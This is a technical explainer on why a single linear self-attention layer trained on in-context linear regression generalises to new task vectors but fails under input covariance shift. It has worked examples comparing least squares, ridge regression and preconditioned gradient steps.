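# Linear self-attention trained on in-context regression: why it survives new tasks and fails on new input covariances

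## What is the model trained to do, and what can change at test time?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a large language model given a few French words and their English translations will translate the next French word. This ability is difficult to study with language tasks, because we can't easily tell which tasks the training text already contained or how good the best possible answer would be. Much of the theory therefore uses linear regression, which statisticians have understood for two centuries. The network receives a few numerical inputs, each with a label produced by the same hidden linear rule, and must predict the label of one more input.

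*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) shows that a single layer of linear self-attention, trained on many small regression problems, can solve new ones. Linear self-attention is a simplified form of the mechanism at the core of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The layer's predictions stay good when the hidden rule changes a great deal, but they go wrong when the inputs are spread out differently from the training inputs, even if the examples still determine the rule completely. Both facts follow from a short formula for the trained layer, but stating them precisely requires some definitions.

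### Regression from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave the problem its usual form. Each prompt begins with a fresh random draw of a task vector $w$ with $d$ coordinates. The prompt then lists labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and ends with a query input $x_{\text{query}}$ that has no label. Training runs over a long stream of such prompts and adjusts the network's weights to lower the average squared error

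$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(\hat y - w \cdot x_{\text{query}}\big)^2 ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's output. The network never receives $w$ itself. Since $w$ changes with every prompt, there is no point in storing any particular $w$ in the weights; what lowers the loss is a procedure that turns examples into a prediction. The number of labelled examples is $N$ in training prompts and $M$ at test time, and the two can differ. (Garg and colleagues in fact had their network predict every label in the prompt from the pairs before it, so that one prompt supplied many problems of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues keep only the final query.)

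In the main experiment, $d$ was 20, and both the inputs and the task vectors came from a standard Gaussian distribution. The network was a full transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, trained on 32 million prompts. Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by $d$, the average squared error of always predicting zero in this setting, so a normalised error of 1 is no better than predicting zero. The trained network's normalised error was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. Memorised task vectors cannot explain this, since even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2. The weights must therefore encode some method of regression, but it is hard to say which.

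### Three ways to fit the examples

The candidates are textbook procedures, and a small prompt shows how they differ. It has $d = 2$, $w = (1, 3)$, and two examples, $x_1 = (2, 0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with label 3. The query is $(1, 1)$, so the right answer is 4.

These inputs reach further along the first axis than along the second. The covariance matrix is the standard record of such differences. For inputs with mean zero it is $\Lambda = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$: the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how far the coordinates rise and fall together. Averaging $x_i x_i^\top$ over the two examples gives an estimate of it,

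$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} x_i x_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 4 here. Garg and colleagues' training prompts use an identity covariance, which has κ = 1, so the inputs vary equally in every direction.

Now let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as its rows and $y$ the column of labels. Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the vector with the smallest squared error on the examples:

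$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

In the example, $X^\top X$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and $X^\top y = (4, 3)$. Hence $\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (1, 3)$ and the prediction is exactly 4. The inverse corrects for the inputs' unequal scale along the two coordinates. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse does not exist and infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The convention is to take the shortest one. With only the first example, this gives $(1, 0)$ and a prediction of 1.

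Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on long vectors:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

With λ = 1 the estimate shrinks to $(0.8, 1.5)$ and the prediction to 2.3. Shrinkage only adds error here because the labels are exact, but it helps when they are noisy. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, 2022) recall the standard Bayesian result that if the coordinates of $w$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor. As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and ridge regression becomes OLS.

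The cheapest of the three procedures is a single step of gradient descent. Start from $w = 0$ and move against the gradient of the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With step size η the step ends at

$$\hat w_{\text{GD}} = \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

In the example this is η times the average of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, or $η(2, 1.5)$. With η = 1 the prediction is 3.5, which looks reasonable largely by luck, since the first coordinate is twice what it should be and the second is half. No single η corrects both, because the first coordinate requires η = 0.5 and the second requires η = 2. More examples do not help either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Lambda w$ as the prompt grows, so a plain gradient step recovers $w$ only when the inputs spread equally in all directions.

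### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer operates on a matrix whose columns are called tokens, and self-attention is the step in which each column takes in information from the others. The layer multiplies every column by three learned matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector. (The query vector is an unlucky namesake of the query input; every column has one.) The inner product of one column's query vector with another column's key vector is a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive weights that add up to one. The layer then adds to each column the weighted average of the value vectors. For a prompt matrix $E$,

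$$f_{\text{softmax}}(E) = E + W^P W^V E \cdot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^K E)^\top W^Q E}{\rho}\right),$$

where ρ is a fixed scaling constant and the $W$'s hold the learned weights.

Linear self-attention is the same layer without the softmax. The scores stay plain inner products, which may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The learned matrices now act only in pairs, so Zhang and colleagues merge each pair into one:

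$$f_{\text{LSA}}(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{\rho}.$$

For regression they place each input above its label, and set ρ to the number of examples. The inputs fill the upper $d$ rows, the labels fill the last row, and a zero stands where the query's label belongs. The general matrix and the one for the small example are

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

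The prediction appears where the zero was, in the bottom-right corner of the layer's output.

Suppose the layer has the simplest weights, so that each score is the inner product $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and each value is the label $y_i$. The two examples then have scores 2 and 1. Linear attention multiplies each score by its label, adds the products, and divides by the number of examples: $(2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3)/2 = 3.5$. (The query's own column contributes nothing, since its label entry is zero.) One gradient step gave the same number, and the match is not specific to this example. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a linear self-attention layer reproduce one gradient step on any regression prompt. A softmax over the same two scores gives attention weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of 2.27.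 Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is always between the labels 2 and 3 and cannot reach 4.

### Task, query and covariate shift

During training, Zhang and colleagues draw each task vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian and the inputs from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ. At test time, following Garg and colleagues, they separately vary the distributions of the labelling rule, the labelled inputs, and the query.

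A task shift is a change in the distribution of the rule that produces the labels, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{rule}}^{\text{test}} \neq \mathcal{D}_{\text{rule}}^{\text{train}}$. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) uses this same regression example to explain that a new test vector $w$ drawn from the training distribution is a new task but not a task shift. A vector such as $(30, -50)$, far outside what a standard Gaussian produces, would be a task shift. So would noise on labels that were exact in training, or labels that are not a linear function of the inputs.

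A query shift occurs when the query no longer comes from the same distribution as the labelled inputs in the same prompt, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{query}}^{\text{test}} \neq \mathcal{D}_x^{\text{test}}$. For instance, the labelled inputs may keep their training distribution while the query vector is ten times as long.

A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the labelled inputs, $\mathcal{D}_x^{\text{test}} \neq \mathcal{D}_x^{\text{train}}$ ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). Suppose the training inputs have variances 2 and 0.5 along the two axes, and the test inputs have variances 8 and 0.5. The first coordinate is now typically twice as large, though the rule $w$ may be one that training could easily have produced. Usually the query comes from the new distribution as well. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists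 several forms that researchers have tried: inputs that all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a shifted mean, a random change of covariance, and a skewed covariance. In the skewed version, from Garg and colleagues, the eigenvalues fall off as $1/i^2$, so in 20 dimensions κ is 400. The sections below focus mainly on the covariance, written Λ for the training inputs and Λ′ for the test inputs.

### Why least squares is the yardstick

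Without noise the labels satisfy $y = Xw$, and substituting this into the OLS formula gives

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top X \, w = w .$$

The two copies of $X^\top X$ cancel as long as the prompt contains $d$ linearly independent inputs, regardless of Λ and Λ′. After a covariate shift, the prompt therefore still contains all the information needed for a perfect answer, so a predictor that fails does so because of its method. OLS is a less reliable benchmark when labels are noisy or prompts are very short, because it then makes errors too, and ridge regression may do better.

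Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, rewrites the OLS prediction as attention without a softmax, in which the label $y_i$ has the weight $x_{\text{query}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$. In the small example the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the prediction is $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 4$. OLS computes $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ from each prompt, whereas training fixes the corresponding matrix in a linear attention layer before the test prompt arrives. The layer would have trouble computing the inverse from the prompt because, as Hagiwara (2026) observes in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, a matrix inverse needs division, while attention computes products of its inputs.

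A layer with a fixed matrix can nevertheless match OLS. Suppose the layer predicts $x_{\text{query}}^\top A \,(\text{average of } y_i x_i)$, where $A$ is fixed as the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 2, the inverse of the covariance estimated above. On the example prompt, $A$ maps $(2, 1.5)$ to $(1, 3)$, and the layer predicts 4, the same as OLS. With those two inputs, the layer would agree with OLS for every task vector, so testing it on new tasks would not distinguish the two methods. Now suppose the first input coordinate is doubled, so that $x_1$ becomes $(4, 0)$ and its label 4, while the query stays at $(1, 1)$. OLS still finds $(1, 3)$ and predicts 4. But the average of $y_i x_i$ is now $(8, 1.5)$, which $A$ maps to $(4, 3)$, so the layer predicts 7.

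This is why a good match with OLS on familiar prompts is limited evidence about the algorithm inside a network. Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of a 16-layer transformer, trained on 8-dimensional problems, differed from those of OLS by less than 0.01 in normalised squared error for almost any number of examples. The short prompts in that comparison provide some evidence, since the covariance of a few random inputs differs greatly from Λ and a fixed matrix would do badly on them. On long prompts the covariance is close to Λ, so a fixed matrix and a true least-squares solver give nearly the same answers until the input distribution changes. The comparison used only the training distribution, so it could not show what happens after such a change. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest such change on their own single layer by multiplying every input by a constant. This affects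 the trained layer but not OLS, so they conclude that the layer runs a different algorithm, however much its predictions may resemble those of OLS.

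## What does the trained layer compute?

After training, the layer multiplies the average of the prompt's $y_i x_i$ by a fixed matrix, and then takes the inner product with the query. Zhang and colleagues prove this and give the matrix in closed form:

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = \left[\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I\right]^{-1}.$$

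The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ, is the total variance of the inputs. If the training prompts are very long, the $1/N$ terms are negligible and $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. $A$ depends only on the covariance of the training inputs and the length of the training prompts, so it stays the same whatever the test prompt contains.

### The conditions of the theorem

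As in the previous section, the training data have Gaussian inputs with covariance Λ, standard Gaussian task vectors and exact labels. The loss is an average over infinitely many prompts, so the layer cannot overfit a finite training set. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The theorem also requires the weights to start in a particular form:

$$W^{PV}(0) = s\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ}(0) = s\begin{pmatrix} \Theta\Theta^\top & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

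Here Θ is a $d \times d$ matrix with $\Theta\Lambda \neq 0$, scaled so that the squared entries of $\Theta\Theta^\top$ sum to 1. A random matrix almost always meets both conditions after rescaling. The starting scale $s$ must be small enough that $s^2\sqrt d$ times the largest eigenvalue of $A^{-1}$ is less than 2. With $d = 20$, $N = 40$ and Λ = I, any positive $s$ below about 0.54 works.

### From two weight matrices to one

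The prediction is a single entry of the layer's output, so it depends only on the bottom row of $W^{PV}$ and on all but the last column of $W^{KQ}$. When $d = 20$, that is 441 of the 882 weights. The initialisation sets 40 of these to zero, and they stay at zero throughout training because their gradients are averages of odd powers of $w$, which cancel since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. The remaining weights are the number $v$ in the bottom-right corner of $W^{PV}$ and the $d \times d$ block $U$ in the upper left of $W^{KQ}$.

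To see what these compute, write $\hat\Lambda = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the covariance estimated from one prompt. The layer's formula contains the product

$$\frac1N EE^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \hat\Lambda + \frac1N x_{\text{query}}x_{\text{query}}^\top & \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i \\ \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i^\top & \frac1N\sum_i y_i^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight $v$ selects the bottom row, and $U$ acts on that row's first $d$ entries. The prediction is therefore $v\,(\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i)^\top U x_{\text{query}}$, which is the formula above with $A = vU^\top$.

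### Which matrix is best

The best $A$ follows from a short calculation. The labels are exact, so the average of $y_i x_i$ equals $\hat\Lambda w$, and the prediction misses the true label by $x_{\text{query}}^\top(A\hat\Lambda - I)w$. Squaring this and averaging over the task vector, the query and the examples gives

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Lambda\left(A\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]A^\top - A\Lambda - \Lambda A^\top + I\right)\right].$$

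This is quadratic in $A$, and its derivative is zero when $A\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2] = \Lambda$. If every prompt had exactly the covariance Λ, then $\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]$ would be $\Lambda^2$ and the best matrix would be $\Lambda^{-1}$. But $\hat\Lambda$ fluctuates from prompt to prompt. Its square is an average over $N^2$ pairs of examples. The $N(N-1)$ pairs of different examples contribute $\Lambda^2$ each. The $N$ pairs of an example with itself contribute $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top xx^\top]$, which for a Gaussian is $2\Lambda^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda$. Together,

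$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2] = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\Lambda ,$$

and solving for $A$ gives the matrix in the theorem.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, interpret the same solution as a regression. Its features are the $d^2$ products of one entry of the average $y_i x_i$ and one entry of the query. The prediction is linear in these features, and the entries of $A$ are the coefficients that best fit the query labels across all training prompts. Training therefore performs least squares once, over the whole collection of prompts, and the trained layer does not repeat it on the examples in a new prompt.

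### Why gradient flow finds the minimum

Training adjusts $v$ and $U$ rather than $A$ itself, which depends on their product. The prediction is therefore a quadratic function of the weights, and the squared error is a polynomial of degree four. This loss is not convex. Reversing the signs of both $v$ and $U$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so if $(v, U)$ is a minimum, $(-v, -U)$ is too. At the midpoint between them, all the weights are zero and the layer predicts zero for every query. The loss there is higher than at either minimum, which is impossible for a convex function.

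Only the factorisation causes this difficulty. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) train $A$ directly, which makes the loss convex with a unique minimiser. When $v$ and $U$ are trained as separate parameters, the gradient vanishes at the origin even though the loss there is far from minimal, so gradient flow that starts at the origin stays there.

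Zhang and colleagues deal with this through a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. A loss $L$ with minimum value $L^*$ satisfies one if, for some constant $\mu > 0$,

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(L - L^*).$$

The inequality $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 \ge \mu(L - L^*)$, with $\mu > 0$, means that the gradient can be zero only where the loss is at its global minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so the gap $L - L^*$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$, even if the loss isn't convex. The inequality fails at the origin, so it cannot hold for all weights. Zhang and colleagues instead prove it along the training path, by showing that the path stays bounded away from the origin.

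The argument has three steps. First, $v^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $U$ at the start, and gradient flow preserves this balance. Second, the limit on $s$ ensures that the untrained layer does slightly better than predicting zero. Gradient flow never increases the loss, and $v = 0$ would mean predicting zero, so $v$ can never reach 0. Third, $v$ cannot come close to 0, because $U$ would then be tiny as well, the predictions would be nearly zero, and the loss would be above its starting value. So $v$ has a positive lower bound, which implies the PL inequality. The product $vU$ converges to $A$, and the balance condition determines how $A$ is divided between the two factors.

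The guaranteed rate μ is roughly proportional to $s^2$ when $s$ is small, so the guarantee is weak for a layer that starts near zero. In that case, according to Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, then drops abruptly. Their model has several attention heads in parallel, again with the unneeded weights starting at zero. Its only fixed points are an unstable set at the origin and the set of global minima, and training converges to the same $A$.

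Practical transformers keep the key and query matrices separate, which changes how training reaches the solution. In an experiment with $d = 4$, $N = 31$ and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the four eigenvectors of Λ, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw the loss fall in four abrupt drops, with one more eigenvector entering $A$ at each drop. If training stops early, the layer therefore ignores some directions, usually those in which the inputs vary least. Once $A$ includes all four eigenvectors, it is the matrix in the theorem.

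The assumption of infinitely many prompts can also be relaxed. Wu and colleagues train $A$ by stochastic gradient descent, using each of $T$ prompts once. In the worst case, which includes Λ = I, their bound on the excess error falls as $d^2/T$, up to logarithmic factors. It can fall much faster if a few directions carry most of the input variance. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training dynamics exactly for a fixed set of prompts. They hold the value matrix constant, which makes the prediction linear in the remaining $d(d+1)$ weights. Each prompt constrains at most one combination of those weights, so with $d = 20$, fewer than 420 prompts leave some combinations undetermined. Without weight decay, those combinations keep their initial values. Garg and colleagues used 32 million prompts, far more than $d^2 = 400$ or $d(d+1) = 420$.

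### One preconditioned gradient step

The formula is the plain gradient step of the previous section with the matrix $A$ in place of the step size η. The matrix is a preconditioner, which rescales the step so that all directions are fitted at the same rate. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) state the general equivalence in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. With all other weights at zero, each linear attention layer performs one step $w \leftarrow w - A\nabla R(w)$, where $R$ is half the mean squared error on the prompt's examples.

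The preconditioner $A$ allows a different step size in each direction, which a single η cannot. A layer trained on very long prompts with the covariance from the earlier two-dimensional example has both required step sizes, 0.5 and 2, on the diagonal of $A$. When Λ = I, all directions need the same step size, so $A$ is a multiple of the identity and the layer performs plain gradient descent, as it does with the weights that von Oswald and colleagues had constructed by hand.

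Wu and colleagues describe the computation as a regularised Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For regression on a prompt, that matrix is $\hat\Lambda$, the prompt's own covariance estimate, and a single Newton step from any starting point gives the exact OLS solution. The trained layer instead uses $A$, which approximates the inverse of the average $\hat\Lambda$ over the training prompts. Its step therefore matches Newton's only to the extent that the new prompt's $\hat\Lambda$ resembles that average. The same qualification applies when Zhang, Singh and colleagues call the converged layer's algorithm approximately least squares.

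The prompt contributes only one vector, the average of $y_i x_i$. The task vector $w$ affects the prediction only through this average, so a new task does little harm. The layer never uses the prompt's input covariance, although the upper-left block of $\frac1N EE^\top$ contains an estimate of it. The weights that could pass this block to the output are zero, and nonzero values would not help much. They would add a fixed linear function of $\hat\Lambda$ that doesn't depend on the labels, whereas OLS multiplies the label information by the inverse of $\hat\Lambda$. All the layer's information about input covariance is in $A$, which is fixed after training. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar convergence theorem for training prompts with varying covariances, and there too the limit is one fixed matrix.

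### What short training prompts cost

The terms with $1/N$ make $A$ smaller than $\Lambda^{-1}$, so the layer underestimates $w$. Along an eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue λ, a long test prompt lets the layer recover only the fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac1N\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{\lambda}\right)}$$

of the true coefficient. The loss is greatest where the inputs vary least. With variances 2 and 0.5 and $N = 10$, the fractions are 0.82 and 0.625. On the example prompt, where $w = (1, 3)$ and the right answer is 4, the layer would act as if $w$ were about $(0.82, 1.88)$ and would predict 2.69.

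For Λ = I the matrix is simply $A = aI$, with $a = 1/(1 + (d+1)/N)$. With $d = 20$ and $N = 40$, $a = 40/61$, or about 0.656. The normalised error on test prompts with $M$ examples works out to

$$(1-a)^2 + a^2\,\frac{d+1}{M}.$$

The second term comes from random variation among the test inputs and disappears as $M$ grows. The first comes from the shrinkage and does not depend on $M$. Here it is $0.344^2$, or about 0.12, so even with unlimited test examples, the error would be about 12% of the error from always predicting zero. OLS would give the exact answer after 20 examples.

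The shrinkage is still the best choice for prompts of the training length, as the normalised errors in the table show. These errors come from the formula above, with $d = 20$ and Λ = I.

| Layer | $M = 40$ | $M = 100$ | $M = 400$ | $M \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with $N = 40$ ($A = 0.656\,I$) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| No shrinkage ($A = I$) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Trained separately for each length ($N = M$) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 |

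At 40 examples, a layer with $A = I$ would have an error of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for the trained layer. With few examples, the average of $y_i x_i$ is a noisy estimate of $w$, and shrinking it reduces its expected squared error. But training fixes the amount of shrinkage for one prompt length, and the layer applies the same amount to much longer prompts, where it is no longer needed.

Wu and colleagues' version of the theorem includes label noise, which helps to explain the trace term. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coordinates of $w$ have variance $\tau^2$, then $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ in the formula for $A$ becomes $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) + \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The total input variance therefore has the same effect on $A$ as label noise. This makes sense because a single gradient step estimates each coefficient by correlating the labels with one input coordinate,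 and the other coordinates' effects on the labels act as noise in that correlation. In the example with $d = 20$, the trace contributes 20, so adding label noise of variance 1 would only lower $a$ from 0.656 to 0.645. Ahn and colleagues similarly describe the trace term as a regulariser that is stronger for short prompts and high-variance inputs.

For general Λ, Zhang and colleagues bound the error that remains as $M \to \infty$ by $(1 + 2d + d^2\kappa)\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N^2$, where κ is the condition number of Λ. In the example, the bound is 0.28 after normalisation, about twice the true value of 0.12. Its $1/N^2$ scaling is more informative than its value. Lengthening the training prompts from 40 examples to 400 would reduce the remaining error from 0.12 to about 0.0025, whereas the error due to short test prompts falls only as $1/M$.

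Wu and colleagues also conclude that the layer's error nearly matches that of optimally tuned ridge regression when $M$ is close to $N$. This cannot be true in general when the labels have no noise. With $M = N = 40$, for example, the best ridge regression is then OLS, which makes no error, while the layer's normalised error is 0.34. The layer compares better when noise dominates the labels, because ridge regression then has to shrink its estimates heavily too.

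### How the concurrent results differ

Three groups independently derived the optimal single layer in mid-2023. Ahn and colleagues assume the same data as Zhang and colleagues and derive the same matrix, writing it eigenvalue by eigenvalue. They prove that this matrix gives a global minimum of the loss but, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) also notes, they do not prove that training converges to it. Zhang and colleagues prove this convergence.

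*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) also characterises the minimum without analysing training, and it allows noisy labels. It shows that every global minimiser performs one plain gradient step when the inputs have identity covariance. The proof first rewrites the loss as a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Among the functions the layer can compute, a single gradient step is therefore the closest to ridge regression.

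With other input covariances, the preconditioner found by Mahankali and colleagues is exactly $\Lambda^{-1}$ times a step size, even for short prompts. This differs from the other two papers because they draw the task vectors from a Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, so that low-variance inputs tend to have large coefficients and every direction contributes equally to the labels. A change of variables then reduces the problem to identity covariance, where the shrinkage is the same in all directions. For variances 2 and 0.5, $N = 10$ and negligible noise, the layer would recover a fraction of 0.77 of both coefficients, instead of 0.82 and 0.625. The distribution of training tasks therefore affects $A$, but only through the shrinkage, and the effect fades as the training prompts grow longer.

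Mahankali and colleagues also train the layer on nonlinear rules, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The optimal layer still performs one gradient step of linear regression if the inputs have identity covariance and rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the labels does not change the distribution of rules. Under these conditions, the choice of rules can change only the step size.

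## Why does a new task vector do little harm?

With exact labels, the average of $y_i x_i$ in a test prompt is $\hat\Lambda w$, where $\hat\Lambda$ is the prompt's own covariance estimate. The trained layer therefore predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \hat\Lambda w .$$

Suppose the test inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs, so Λ′ = Λ. If the prompts are long both in training and at test time, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and $\hat\Lambda$ is close to Λ. The two matrices nearly cancel, so the prediction is close to the right answer, $x_{\text{query}} \cdot w$. This argument doesn't depend on how $w$ was chosen, so it holds for a vector such as $(30, -50)$ as well as for a typical draw from a standard Gaussian.

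The cancellation is not exact on short prompts, but the prediction is still linear in $w$. Doubling $w$ doubles both the prediction and the right answer, so the normalised error stays the same. When Λ = I, the normalised error doesn't depend on the direction of $w$ either. The layer with $d = 20$ and $N = 40$ from the previous section therefore has a normalised error of 0.34 on prompts of 40 examples for every task vector, including one a thousand times longer than any in training.

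### The error, term by term

Zhang and colleagues also cover prompts whose labels follow no linear rule. They assume that the examples and the query, with its true label, are independent draws from one distribution, and that the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Λ. Let $w^* = \Lambda^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]$ be the weights of the best linear predictor for that distribution, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the vector $yx$. The expected squared error is then exactly

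$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(w^*\!\cdot x - y)^2}_{\text{best linear predictor}} + \underbrace{\frac1M \operatorname{tr}(C A\Lambda A)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(x_{\text{query}}^\top (I - A\Lambda)\, w^*\big)^2}_{\text{shrinkage error}} .$$

The best linear predictor has zero error when the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs. Otherwise, its error comes from the part of the labels that no linear rule can predict.

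Sampling error arises because the average of $y_i x_i$ fluctuates around its mean, $\Lambda w^*$, with a variance that falls as $1/M$.

Shrinkage error is the error caused by short training prompts, which the previous section described. The matrix $I - A\Lambda$ equals $\frac1N A(\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) I)$, and squaring it gives the rate $1/N^2$.

The guarantee only compares the layer with the best linear predictor, so if that predictor is poor, the layer's predictions will be poor too.

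### Noisy and nonlinear labels

Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the test labels adds $\sigma^2\Lambda$ to $C$. This increases the sampling error, which averages out over long prompts. For the layer with $d = 20$, $N = 40$ and $\Lambda = I$, noise in a prompt of 40 examples adds about $0.22\,\sigma^2$ to the squared error, compared with about $1.05\,\sigma^2$ for OLS. The layer is less sensitive to the noise because it shrinks its estimate and never inverts a noisy matrix. With standard Gaussian task vectors, it has a lower error than OLS on such prompts once the noise variance exceeds about 8, where the labels without noise have a variance of 20.

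If the rule is the nonlinear $y = (w \cdot x)^3$ and $w \cdot x$ has variance 1, the best linear fit is $3\,(w \cdot x)$. With long prompts the layer predicts this fit. The labels have a mean square of 15, of which the fit explains 9, so the layer's mean squared error is 6. If the rule is $y = (w \cdot x)^2$ instead, the best linear fit is zero, and the layer's prediction approaches zero as prompts get longer, even though the labels contain no noise.

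*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu et al., 2026) shows that training on the nonlinear rule does not help. The result is for labels $y = f(w \cdot x)$ plus noise, in the limit of many dimensions, with the same $f$ in training and testing. The analysis expands $f$ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their input is a standard Gaussian. The coefficient of the linear polynomial is $c_1 = \mathbb{E}[z f(z)]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If $c_1$ is not zero, the layer's error is the same as on the linear rule $c_1 (w \cdot x)$ with extra label noise, whose variance is the sum of the other squared coefficients. For the sine function, the linear part accounts for about 85% of the labels' variance and the remaining 15% acts as noise. The paper's simulations with 64 dimensions confirmed the equivalence for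 the sine.

More training prompts, more training tasks and longer prompts do not remove that noise. When $c_1$ is zero, training is harmful because the layer fits accidental patterns in its $n$ training prompts. For $n > d^2$, its error is $n/(n - d^2)$ times that of always predicting zero, so it is twice as large when $n = 2d^2$.

### Unfamiliar queries

The model estimates the task vector from the examples alone, as $\hat w = A \cdot (\text{average of } y_i x_i)$, and then predicts $x_{\text{query}} \cdot \hat w$. If the prompts are long enough for $\hat w$ to be close to $w$, the query can come from almost any distribution. Scaling the query by ten multiplies both the squared error and the squared label by 100, so their ratio stays the same.

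When a prompt has fewer than $d$ examples, a query chosen based on the examples can be orthogonal to all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model then predicts zero, as Garg and colleagues had observed in full transformers. The true label is usually not zero, but the examples contain no information about it, and zero is the best guess if task vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution. OLS also predicts zero if it takes the shortest vector that fits the examples.

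For the linear layer, however, this is guaranteed only when $A$ is a multiple of the identity. Suppose $A$ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2, the prompt has one example at $(1, 1)$ with label $y$, and the query is $(1, -1)$. The two inputs are orthogonal, but the prediction is $(0.5 - 2)\,y = -1.5\,y$ because the preconditioner $A$ weights the two coordinates differently.

### Directions that mattered little in training

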